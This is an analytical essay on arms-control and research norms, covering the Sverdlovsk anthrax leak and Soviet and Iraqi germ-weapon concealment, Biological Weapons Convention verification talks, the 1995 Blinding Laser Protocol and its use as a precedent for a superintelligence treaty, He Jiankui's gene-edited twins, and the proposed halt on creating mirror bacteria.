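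Five army reservists who lived and worked in other parts of the city helped to establish the date, because they had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April. Local airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but fewer than 2 per cent of the airport's reports for the rest of the month showed wind from that direction. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound.

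People fell ill along a straight line that matched one day's wind, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have caused. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* also supports airborne spread, describing autopsies that consistently found chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the leak released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

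The death toll is less certain than the cause. Some witnesses put it at about 105, and one article put it at a thousand. The count of 66 has much better evidence. The researchers thought their main list might include most or all of the dead, but nobody can be sure without the confiscated records.

The deaths at Sverdlovsk did not breach the ban on using germ weapons, because no one had attacked the city. A weapon can therefore kill people before anyone uses it, and some researchers worry that AI systems could likewise do serious harm during development.

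It is harder to prove from the leak alone that the work at Compound 19 was illegal. Officials there later said they had been developing a better vaccine, and Meselson and colleagues did not find out what the staff were doing or why the spores escaped. Geneticists have since sequenced anthrax from two victims. According to Miller's *Anthrax mystery*, it was an ordinary strain, similar to ones used for vaccines. The strain is consistent with both vaccine and weapons work, so the case against the compound depends on what defectors and officials later revealed about the wider programme.

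### Defectors, a false reply and an admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main Soviet laboratories, defected to Britain. The following spring the American and British governments asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Biopreparat helped to write the reply, and Alibek, who had not yet defected, took it to the foreign ministry. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told him that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek later called the reply a lie from beginning to end.

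American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. As early as 1986, Soviet officials had discussed destroying the stocks of germ weapons, which were the most incriminating evidence, while keeping the rest of the programme, including its laboratories and standby factories.

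Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's successor, admitted under American pressure in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme. He promised to abolish it but left the officers who ran it in their jobs. In September that year, after more defections, Russia agreed to let foreign visitors into its military laboratories. Its negotiators then obstructed the arrangements until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Zilinskas writes that under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

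Western governments learned much more about Biopreparat than about the army's part of the programme. They paid to convert Biopreparat's former plants to civilian work, which gave them access to the buildings. Zilinskas notes in an earlier article that the defectors' accounts also cover only the supposedly civilian side. Nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether or when the military side stopped its offensive work.

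### Iraq

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. In the meantime it built a germ weapons programme disguised as pharmaceutical research. McCauley and Payne write that the rest of the world discovered this only when inspectors entered the country after the war.

The UN Security Council had made inspections a condition of the ceasefire, so the inspectors had far greater powers than the Convention has ever given anyone. It still took them four years to discredit Iraq's cover story. They found that Iraq had imported much more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons programmes, defected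 that August.

Inspectors can therefore expose a dual-use programme, and the quantity of material can reveal it. But these inspectors were dealing with a defeated government and had help from a defector, and few states would accept such inspections voluntarily.

### From limiting capabilities back to a taboo on use

McCauley and Payne argue that the ban on germ weapons has been turning back into a rule against using them. They take their reasoning from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two strategists of the early nuclear age who wanted arms control to limit what states can do, because nobody can be sure what states intend. Schelling and Halperin worried most about weapons that tempt an enemy to strike first.

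By this standard the 1972 Convention was a clear improvement on the 1925 Geneva Protocol. McCauley and Payne think governments have lost much of that gain since 2001, when an attempt to add inspections failed. States have continued to strengthen the norm against use. Several, for example, have withdrawn the reservations that let them retaliate in kind under the Protocol. But states have not agreed on how to check laboratories that could make the weapons.

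Many laboratories could make biological weapons. McCauley and Payne cite an estimate that a small laboratory able to produce anthrax would cost about $220,000. They also point to the vast American network of biodefence laboratories, which is legal but looks threatening to other countries. The FBI concluded that an American defence scientist, acting alone, carried out the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001. If it was right, the attacks showed that such scientists could make a deadly weapon. Governments that see these capabilities abroad may start similar research, or attack a country they distrust before it can use the weapons they think it has. The United States gave Iraq's suspected germ weapons as one reason for invading in 2003, but Iraq turned out not to have any.

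This argument overstates how much the law has changed. The Convention still bans development and possession. It has never had an inspection system, and in 2001 governments lost the prospect of one. McCauley and Payne are more convincing about practice, because when nobody can check compliance with the ban, each government has to guess what its rivals' laboratories are doing.

Defenders of the Convention can reply that governments' behaviour shows the norm against development. The United States had an offensive programme before 1969 and did not deny it, whereas today no government admits to having one. McCauley and Payne themselves accept that the treaty made such programmes illegitimate, so a state that wanted one had to hide it. Germ weapons have also spread much less than many commentators feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports on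 the treaty talks, credits the Convention with a major part in this.

Secrecy is weaker evidence for the development norm than it appears, because the Soviet Union was hiding its germ weapons long before any treaty banned them. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that if enemies used gas or germs, the country was "fully prepared" to use them too. Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin's civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, since they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. Armies also keep plans secret for reasons other than shame. The absence of any openly declared programme is better evidence. A weapon can deter only enemies who know about it, so some governments would probably have found it useful to advertise a programme.

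On this evidence, the norm made it impossible for Soviet leaders to defend germ weapons in public or threaten anyone with them openly, but it did not stop them from employing tens of thousands of people to develop them. It may well have restrained less determined governments, but these are hard to identify because a programme that never started leaves few records. Secrecy also harmed people outside the programme. In Sverdlovsk, doctors treated the first victims of Compound 19 without knowing what their patients had breathed in.

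### Why the inspection protocol failed

After the revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq, members of the Convention tried to add a system of inspections. In 1991 they set up a group of scientific and technical experts to study how verification might work. Negotiators then worked on a draft of a legally binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and that December it called for an end to the negotiating group.

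American officials said that the inspections would be expensive and would not catch cheats. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, argued that almost any serious biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work, and that cataloguing them all would be "tantamount to impossible". The officials also said that inspections would endanger the drug industry's trade secrets and the security of American biodefence. Inspections could be both too weak and too intrusive, because honest companies would risk exposing their secrets to inspectors, while a government with a hidden laboratory could leave it undeclared, much as Syria later hid chemical weapons sites.

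Even so, inspectors can be useful without finding every laboratory. Biopreparat was a large organisation, and regular visits would at least have forced it to explain factories that could produce germs by the ton. McCauley and Payne report that other countries wanted binding inspections but could not get them because the United States was opposed. They also cite Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on germ weapons, who thought the Clinton administration had not done enough to overcome domestic resistance before George W. Bush took office.

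The United States proposed other measures, including laws against bioterrorism. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Only 54 states submitted reports by the first deadline. The measure targeted private groups, so it did little to reassure governments about each other's laboratories.

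### Scoring a laboratory without proving its purpose

A proposal that the NTI published in November 2025 tries to avoid the problem of proving intent. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, suggest that assessors should judge a laboratory by how it behaves. They would use four indicators:

- **Technical risk:** whether the laboratory has dangerous germs without a good reason, or lacks the equipment to contain them.
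- **Executive oversight:** whether its leaders, safety committee and senior scientists supervise the work properly.
- **Negligence:** whether it fails to keep records, plan for accidents or vet its staff.
- **Transparency:** whether it hides its methods, describes its aims vaguely or refuses audits.

Assessors would score each indicator from 1 to 4 and could average the results to place the laboratory in one of four tiers, from tier 1 for good practice to tier 4 for strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence. A tier 4 rating could be grounds for a formal investigation. Assessors could give a poor score without directly accusing a government of making weapons, which the three researchers hope would make the system easier to accept. Compound 19 would presumably have scored badly on negligence and transparency, so other governments could have asked for an investigation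 without first proving what the anthrax was for.

Averaging could hide a serious problem, however. Suppose a laboratory has an unjustified stock of a dangerous germ and scores 4 for technical risk, but has excellent management, paperwork and published aims, and scores 1 on everything else:

(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75

That is just below Tier 2, the level for research that is probably peaceful but has some poor safety practices. A competent weapons programme with a convincing cover story could get this result. Assessors could use the worst score instead, but they would then have to investigate many more innocent laboratories.

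Bijl and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles. Governments may fear espionage, poorer countries may lack the money to meet the standards, and the Convention has no trained auditors. They also accept that treating safety and weapons control together can make it harder to tell an accident from a deliberate breach. Assessors also can't score a laboratory they don't know about.

### The talks in late 2026

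Members of the Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group's mandate covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and allows for legally binding measures. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

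The main source of openness at present is the annual reports that members send each other. CBW Events (2025) reported that members had so far submitted 117 for 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row. Well over half the members therefore take part, but a government can give false information about its laboratories in these reports.

By the end of the working group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates their progress, because states do not have to stand by any paragraph unless they agree on the whole document. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep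 Up* (2026) also reports deep disagreement over trade. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on the right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon.

Delegates had settled almost all of the details on verification, but the text only describes what a further working group would discuss and would not create any inspections. A United Nations transcript records a proposal that this group consider prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery, the same things that Article I has banned since 1975.

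The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report for a review conference in 2027. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates in a video message that the Convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

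Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol if the talks fail. CBW Events describes the Protocol as what would be an obvious choice, since it could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks. But the Protocol bans only the use of germ weapons, so governments would put their effort into the norm against use while the ban on development remained without inspections, much as McCauley and Payne feared.

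## Blinding laser weapons: a ban on use that came before the weapon was used

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bars its members from using or selling lasers designed to blind people, but they may still develop, produce and keep them. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans making biological weapons but does not expressly ban using them. Governments agreed to the Protocol when blinding lasers were about to go on sale, and the weapons never became common. If the Protocol is the reason, a norm against using a weapon can hold back its development even when development is allowed.

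### What the Protocol forbids

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ban covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Members also may not transfer these weapons to any state or non-state entity.

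Armies use other lasers for tasks such as measuring distances and guiding bombs, and these can damage eyes by accident. Article 2 requires members to take feasible precautions against this. Article 3 exempts blindness caused incidentally by legitimate use, including use against "optical equipment".

The exemption is awkward because a laser aimed at a pair of binoculars passes through the lenses and blinds the person holding them, without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, argues in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that no one could honestly call such blindness incidental. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, read the text as prohibiting only lasers used against the naked eye.

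Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four states objected that this would require verification, which they had no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. Austria argued successfully for a ban on transfers, pointing out that a member could otherwise pass the weapon to a non-member, which might well use it. The conference declared that the world needed a "total prohibition" of blinding lasers, but left production for a later meeting.

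### The lasers on offer in 1995

In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. In its sales leaflet, Norinco promised that the device would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that wanted a ban, reported in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that the device weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod and that Norinco said it could injure eyes two to three kilometres away.

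The US Army had the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from about 900 metres. The Army described it as a weapon against sights and sensors. It planned to buy about 2,500 at $85,000 to $100,000 each. Two earlier American systems, Stingray and Dazer, went to the Gulf War as prototypes, but nobody fired them.

Blinding lasers had been tried to a limited extent before they were banned. British warships carried a dazzling laser in the early 1980s. Doswald-Beck counts it as the only blinding laser that any country had deployed. American medical intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. But no country was known to have fielded such weapons in significant numbers.

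### How campaigners won over the armed forces

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. When it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought blinding lasers were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the medical effects and the law.

Hardly anyone had used blinding lasers, so campaigners against them had few victims to point to. The cover of the ICRC's 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, instead showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. This let the ICRC draw on the stigma against gas, which was already about seventy years old, rather than having to create a new one.

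Military officials often replied that it was better to be blind than dead. Human Rights Watch answered that armies did not want the lasers as a humane alternative to killing, since soldiers would probably shoot the people they had just blinded. It added that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas burnt retinas do not heal. The military argument still has some force, since Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls it an anomaly that the law forbids lasers that blind people while permitting lasers that burn them to death.

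An appeal to self-interest probably did more to persuade the armed forces. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would have these lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. After that, their own soldiers would face a cheap, portable weapon with no good defence against it, since goggles block only the wavelengths they were designed for. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* says this argument helped persuade armed forces because a world without the weapon looked safer to them than one in which everybody had it. Doswald-Beck writes that Norinco's leaflet convinced many ministries that blinding lasers were not a distant prospect.

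The armed forces also wanted to protect the lasers they already relied on. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. Negotiators therefore placed the duty to take precautions on states instead of individual soldiers and limited the ban to weapons designed to blind.

In January 1995 the United States delegation was the only one still openly rejecting the idea of a protocol. That May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September he announced that the department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, and that it would support negotiations for a ban. His wording went into the Protocol. China had expressed no clear view before the conference,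 but it joined the consensus on 13 October. Its delegate welcomed the first ban in history on an inhumane weapon that nobody had yet used, although the 1899 ban on gas shells was an earlier example.

### What happened to the American and Chinese programmes

The LCMS is the clearest example of a cancellation. The Army awarded a production contract on 31 August 1995, the day before Perry announced his policy. Three weeks later an Army spokesman said the policy did not affect the weapon, because its purpose was to disable optics, according to the Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (1995). On 5 October, the day negotiators in Vienna settled the Protocol's wording, the Army received an order to stop. The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said Perry wanted to lead by "swearing off the development and use" of lasers intended to blind people. American policy therefore went further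 than the Protocol, which does not cover development.

Dazer is a weaker example. The Special Operations Command withdrew it in 1995, but a spokesman said the decision came before Perry's announcement and was not a result of it.

Other American laser work continued under different descriptions. In July 1998 Human Rights Watch (1998) acknowledged that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding programmes, but said that it appeared to be modifying the LCMS and another laser, the Saber 203, as "dazzlers", which are supposed to overwhelm the eyes only temporarily. Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, so the difference between a dazzler and a blinding weapon depends partly on how soldiers use it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* reports that the surviving laser projects were defined strictly as countermeasures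 against electronics.

American troops later used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq to warn approaching drivers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008) considered this lawful because the devices were not designed to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon told the committee that it had no "plans or desire to develop and use blinding laser weapons".

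The Chinese cancellation is harder to confirm. In 1996 Doswald-Beck wrote of "indications" that Norinco had taken its laser off the market. But the company had made 22 ZM-87s and apparently sold several abroad, according to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*. Sales before July 1998, when the Protocol took effect, would not have breached it.

Some of these lasers may have turned up later. In April 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries during a helicopter flight to photograph a Russian merchant ship near the coast of Washington State. Some people suspected a ZM-87, but investigators never confirmed that the ship had a laser. In March 2003 someone aimed a laser at two American helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. UPI's *N. Korea fired laser at troops* (2003) repeats a newspaper report that the laser resembled a Chinese laser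 gun, though the Army did not confirm who was responsible.

Human Rights Watch suggested in 2015 that stigma may help explain why no one had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in war. If Norinco made 22, however, some were produced, and the fairer conclusion is that two countries stopped short of mass production. The Protocol gives no one a right to inspect Norinco's factories, so outsiders can't be sure when its work ended.

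### How a ban on use can discourage development

A weapons developer needs someone to pay for the work, and the Protocol takes away the likely buyers. A member state's army is forbidden to use a blinding laser, so it has little reason to order one. The developer can't export the weapon instead, because the Protocol bans that too. The defence ministry then spends its money on something else, and the firm moves its engineers to lasers it can sell, such as rangefinders. Ambitious officers have little to gain by championing a weapon their troops cannot legally fire. After some years, few people may still know how to build one or want to.

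This would explain how a ban could work without inspections, since developers would stop for their own reasons. The LCMS is good evidence only for the first step, in which the customer cancels the order. The later loss of careers and knowledge is a reasonable inference.

The process depends on what else the technology is good for. Suppose that a weapon is worth F to its developer for the forbidden use and P for every permitted use, and that it costs C to develop. Without a ban, the work is worthwhile if

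F + P > C

A ban that everyone expects to hold reduces F to zero, so the developer has a reason to stop only if P is less than C. In the simplest case, the developer wants the weapon only for the forbidden use, so P is also zero and no benefit remains to justify the cost.

Poison gas was still valuable as a deterrent, which helps to explain why the Geneva Protocol did not stop its development. Nuclear weapons are valuable to their owners for the same reason. The US Marine Corps wanted a laser weapon partly because its enemies might have them, but no government appears to have based its defence on a threat to blind people in return.

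The military could still fund lasers that affect the eyes, as long as they were designed to do so temporarily. These lasers, called dazzlers, were valuable enough that some of the work moved to them.

### Whether anyone wanted the weapons

The rival explanation is that blinding lasers were not much use, so armies would have dropped them anyway. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995 without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the programmes and concluded that the military value was very limited. A soldier firing a laser could not easily tell whether he had hit anything, and long-range guided weapons did most of the same jobs better. Human Rights Watch had a reason to play down the weapons' usefulness, but President Clinton also told the Senate that the armed forces did not need them, in a message printed in the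 U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997).

In December 1983, long before the Protocol, the Army also ended work on C-CLAW, a laser weapon that could have blinded soldiers during close combat. It apparently did so because other research had a higher priority (NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled*).

The Pentagon gave a similar explanation for the end of the LCMS. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that civilian leaders thought the weapon had little value, and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. But the Army had awarded the contract only five weeks earlier, when the backpack was presumably just as heavy. Since then, American policy had changed and the talks in Vienna had progressed. The Marine Corps also wanted a laser weapon, though not urgently, and had ranked one fourteenth among 29 types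 of equipment that it needed for close combat.

The campaign and the talks therefore probably ended the LCMS sooner than doubts about its value alone would have, though those doubts made it easier to give up. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, gave both reasons at the time, saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and met "no ascertainable military requirements". Nixon had a similar mix of motives for giving up germ weapons. The laser case does not show that a ban on use would stop an army from developing a weapon it badly wanted.

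### The Protocol as a precedent for AI

In a 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch offered the Protocol as a model for banning weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the memorandum had failed to address crucial differences between the two technologies. One is that many components of autonomous weapons, such as navigation and object-recognition software, have plenty of civilian buyers.

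*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents a draft treaty under which states would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It cites the Protocol as a precedent for "preventing the development of dangerous new technology" and quotes the Protocol's first article.

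That article forbids using and transferring blinding lasers, so it does not support their description. They concede that its language would not stop someone from testing such a system or making one by accident. But a state could also deliberately develop, mass-produce and stockpile blinding lasers without breaching the Protocol. Its negotiators considered a ban on production and left it out. The Biological Weapons Convention is a much closer legal precedent.

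The Protocol's aims fit the description better. Clinton told the Senate that the United States was committed to preventing the "emergence" of blinding lasers as well as their use. Scher and colleagues also say that precedents can show only that a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective. The Protocol does help them show feasibility, because the United States and China, the two countries their plan depends on most, both agreed to restrict a weapon that their own companies were about to sell.

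But the reason the Protocol may have discouraged development does not apply to superintelligence, which would have enormous value for permitted purposes such as medicine and engineering. P would therefore probably exceed C even if every developer expected a ban on harmful uses to hold. Customers already pay for the systems built along the way, and a developer could also use the finished system for its own research without selling it.

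A blinding laser also harms few people unless someone points it at them, whereas Scher and colleagues fear a system that could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. Their draft therefore forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence and relies on extensive verification. The negotiators in Vienna had avoided the need for such verification by leaving production out of their ban.

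## Heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria: researchers' norms against making something

Governments negotiated the norms on nuclear, chemical, biological and laser weapons. In civilian biology, scientists took the lead in setting two norms, one against making children with edited genes that their own children could inherit, and one against making bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. A Chinese researcher broke the norm on gene-edited children in 2018, but nobody is yet able to make mirror bacteria.

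### Editing an embryo and starting a pregnancy

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place, usually with a tool called CRISPR. When doctors edit a patient's blood cells, the patient's children do not inherit the change. A change to an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting person, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

Many scientists accept editing embryos for research as long as nobody transfers them to a womb. Under British law, the fertility regulator can license experiments on embryos up to 14 days old, but no clinic may implant an edited one.

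The norm on heritable genome editing is closer to a norm against use than to one against development, because researchers may keep improving the technique and must only refrain from using it to make a person. The forbidden step is an ordinary IVF transfer, which any fertility clinic can do. Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory showed in 2012 how to turn CRISPR into an editing tool, thinks heritable editing became inevitable in 2015, before anyone had tried it. In Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019), she traces this to when "the first person started working with human embryos using CRISPR".

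The norm was also conditional. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague", and it did not call for an international ban. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018), the United States and most of Europe effectively banned pregnancies with edited embryos, while Chinese guidelines prohibited embryo research that "violates ethical or moral principles". The American ban is indirect, because Congress forbids the drug regulator to spend money on considering an application for a trial.

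### The experiment in Shenzhen

He Jiankui was a biophysicist and entrepreneur at a university in Shenzhen. In early 2017, at a small meeting in California, he told leading researchers that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital's ethics committee for approval to do it.

Eight couples joined the trial, and in each the husband had HIV. He Jiankui wanted to protect their children from infection later in life by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. The embryos were not at risk from their fathers, because clinics can already wash the virus out of sperm. In October 2018 one of the women gave birth to twin girls, and another was already pregnant. He Jiankui himself said that one twin had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene and so would not be protected.

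He Jiankui seems to have expected to be honoured for creating gene-edited babies. In his ethics application, he predicted a "great science and medicine achievement" and mentioned the Nobel Prize for IVF. Bill Efcavitch, a scientific adviser to his company, asked him why he would take such a risk with his career. Stigma can deter only people who expect it, and he evidently thought that a healthy baby would win his critics over.

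### Sixty people who knew or suspected

He Jiankui's publicist later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing. Several of them strongly disapproved. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped to write the National Academies report, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 telling him why it was wrong and assumed he had talked him out of it, but the trial had already been running for months. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried to slow him down by befriending him.

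Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, learned of the twin pregnancy in April 2018. Mello replied that the experiment risked the child's health, and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." He stayed on as an adviser, according to *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019). Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, says he first discouraged the plan and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. Quake's reply to the news of the pregnancy began, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

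None of these men made the matter public. The story came out in November 2018 because a reporter for MIT Technology Review found the trial in a Chinese registry. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who was not among the sixty, said that the supposed rogue had "an awful lot of company". Most of those who kept silent apparently shared the norm against starting such a pregnancy but had no equally clear norm about reporting someone else who was about to start one. Hurlbut said afterwards that people "weren't clear what to do".

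At a dinner in Hong Kong just after the news broke, He Jiankui told the organisers of a genome-editing summit that he had complied with all the criteria in the 2017 report. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, blames scientific leaders for failing to set a clear enough limit. Alta Charo, who worked on the report, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. She may well be right, since he ignored the existing criteria, but a flat prohibition might have changed what the other sixty felt obliged to do. Under a conditional rule, a worried colleague could reasonably tell him to get his paperwork in order, as Quake did.

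### Punishment by colleagues, journals and a court

Soon after the births became public, more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling the research "crazy". He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded.

Journals also refused him the credit he sought. His publicist had planned to announce the births alongside a published paper, which would have given the work credibility. *Nature* and *JAMA* rejected his manuscripts, according to MIT Technology Review. The Associated Press showed copies to at least three senior American researchers, and one, the gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru, was aghast at the data.

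In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. It also convicted two of his colleagues. The offence was practising medicine illegally, because starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was not yet a specific crime in China. It became one in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

The people who had known faced lighter consequences. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut without releasing details of its review. Rice University in Texas investigated Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor, who had been present when the first couples gave their consent. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* reports that Deem has since left Rice. Through his lawyers, he denies meeting the parents of the edited children or regularly receiving data on them during the trial.

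These sanctions probably frightened other researchers, but they came after the births. Nobody can undo an illegal birth the way a government can destroy an illegal stock of nerve gas, and the children have done nothing wrong, so a norm of this kind can work only by preventing such births.

### New rules and new companies

The World Health Organization responded by appointing a committee of 18 experts, which spent more than two years on recommendations and a governance framework. Metzl, a committee member, recounts this in *Our WHO Expert Committee Report on Human Genome Editing*. The committee's proposals included a confidential way to report suspect research, which might have helped someone in Porteus's position. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

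Investors have meanwhile become interested in embryo editing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had raised $30 million to research it. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Cathy Tie's New York start-up, Origin Genomics, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

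Either company could weaken the norm without breaking it. Much of the criticism in 2018 was that editing was unsafe and that the twins did not need it. Both objections would be much weaker if a company showed that it could safely repair a gene that causes a fatal disease. People who oppose any alteration of human heredity would still object, but the 2017 report did not base the rule on that view.

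### Bacteria built the other way round

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" parts and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with every such molecule reversed. None exists, but scientists might be able to create one in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

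Immune systems depend on molecules fitting together, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and most natural antibiotics might not work. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

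An accident could therefore be as bad as an attack. The builders might make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard. Another scientist could also remove it on purpose, or repeat the work without it. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. The anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk did not spread from person to person, but a mirror bacterium might keep multiplying and spreading indefinitely.

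A norm against releasing mirror bacteria would be of little use if the first leak were irreversible. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so they conclude that prevention has to come before the first organism exists. They also reject the common policy of waiting for early warnings and adapting, because they expect few reliable warnings.

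### The call of December 2024

Adamala and colleagues published their warning in *Science*. An article in Think Global Health by two of the signatories puts their number at 38, including two Nobel laureates, and adds that some had spent years working towards the technology. The warning itself gives no number and mentions only that the group included researchers for whom mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal. Katarzyna Adamala, the first author, was one of these researchers and gave up her own project.

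Most of the 38 researchers were sceptical of the danger at first. Their change of mind is good evidence that they were sincere, since some were opposing work they had hoped to do themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and invite others to refute it, and nobody can test the main prediction safely.

"Confronting risks of mirror life," a 2024 paper in *Science*, recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating them and that funders not pay for it.

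Publicising the danger of a germ also alerts malicious people that it might be worth making. Kalra and colleagues still consider secrecy infeasible, because materials and expertise are available around the world, and destabilising, because rivals would suspect each other. Researchers also need to know about a project before they can form a norm against it.

### Where permitted work stops

Adamala and colleagues would stop work at two points short of a living mirror cell: a complete set of mirror genes, and a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They want no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for other purposes. Such molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make useful drugs. They also think most research on building ordinary synthetic cells should continue, as should studies of how immune systems react to mirror molecules.

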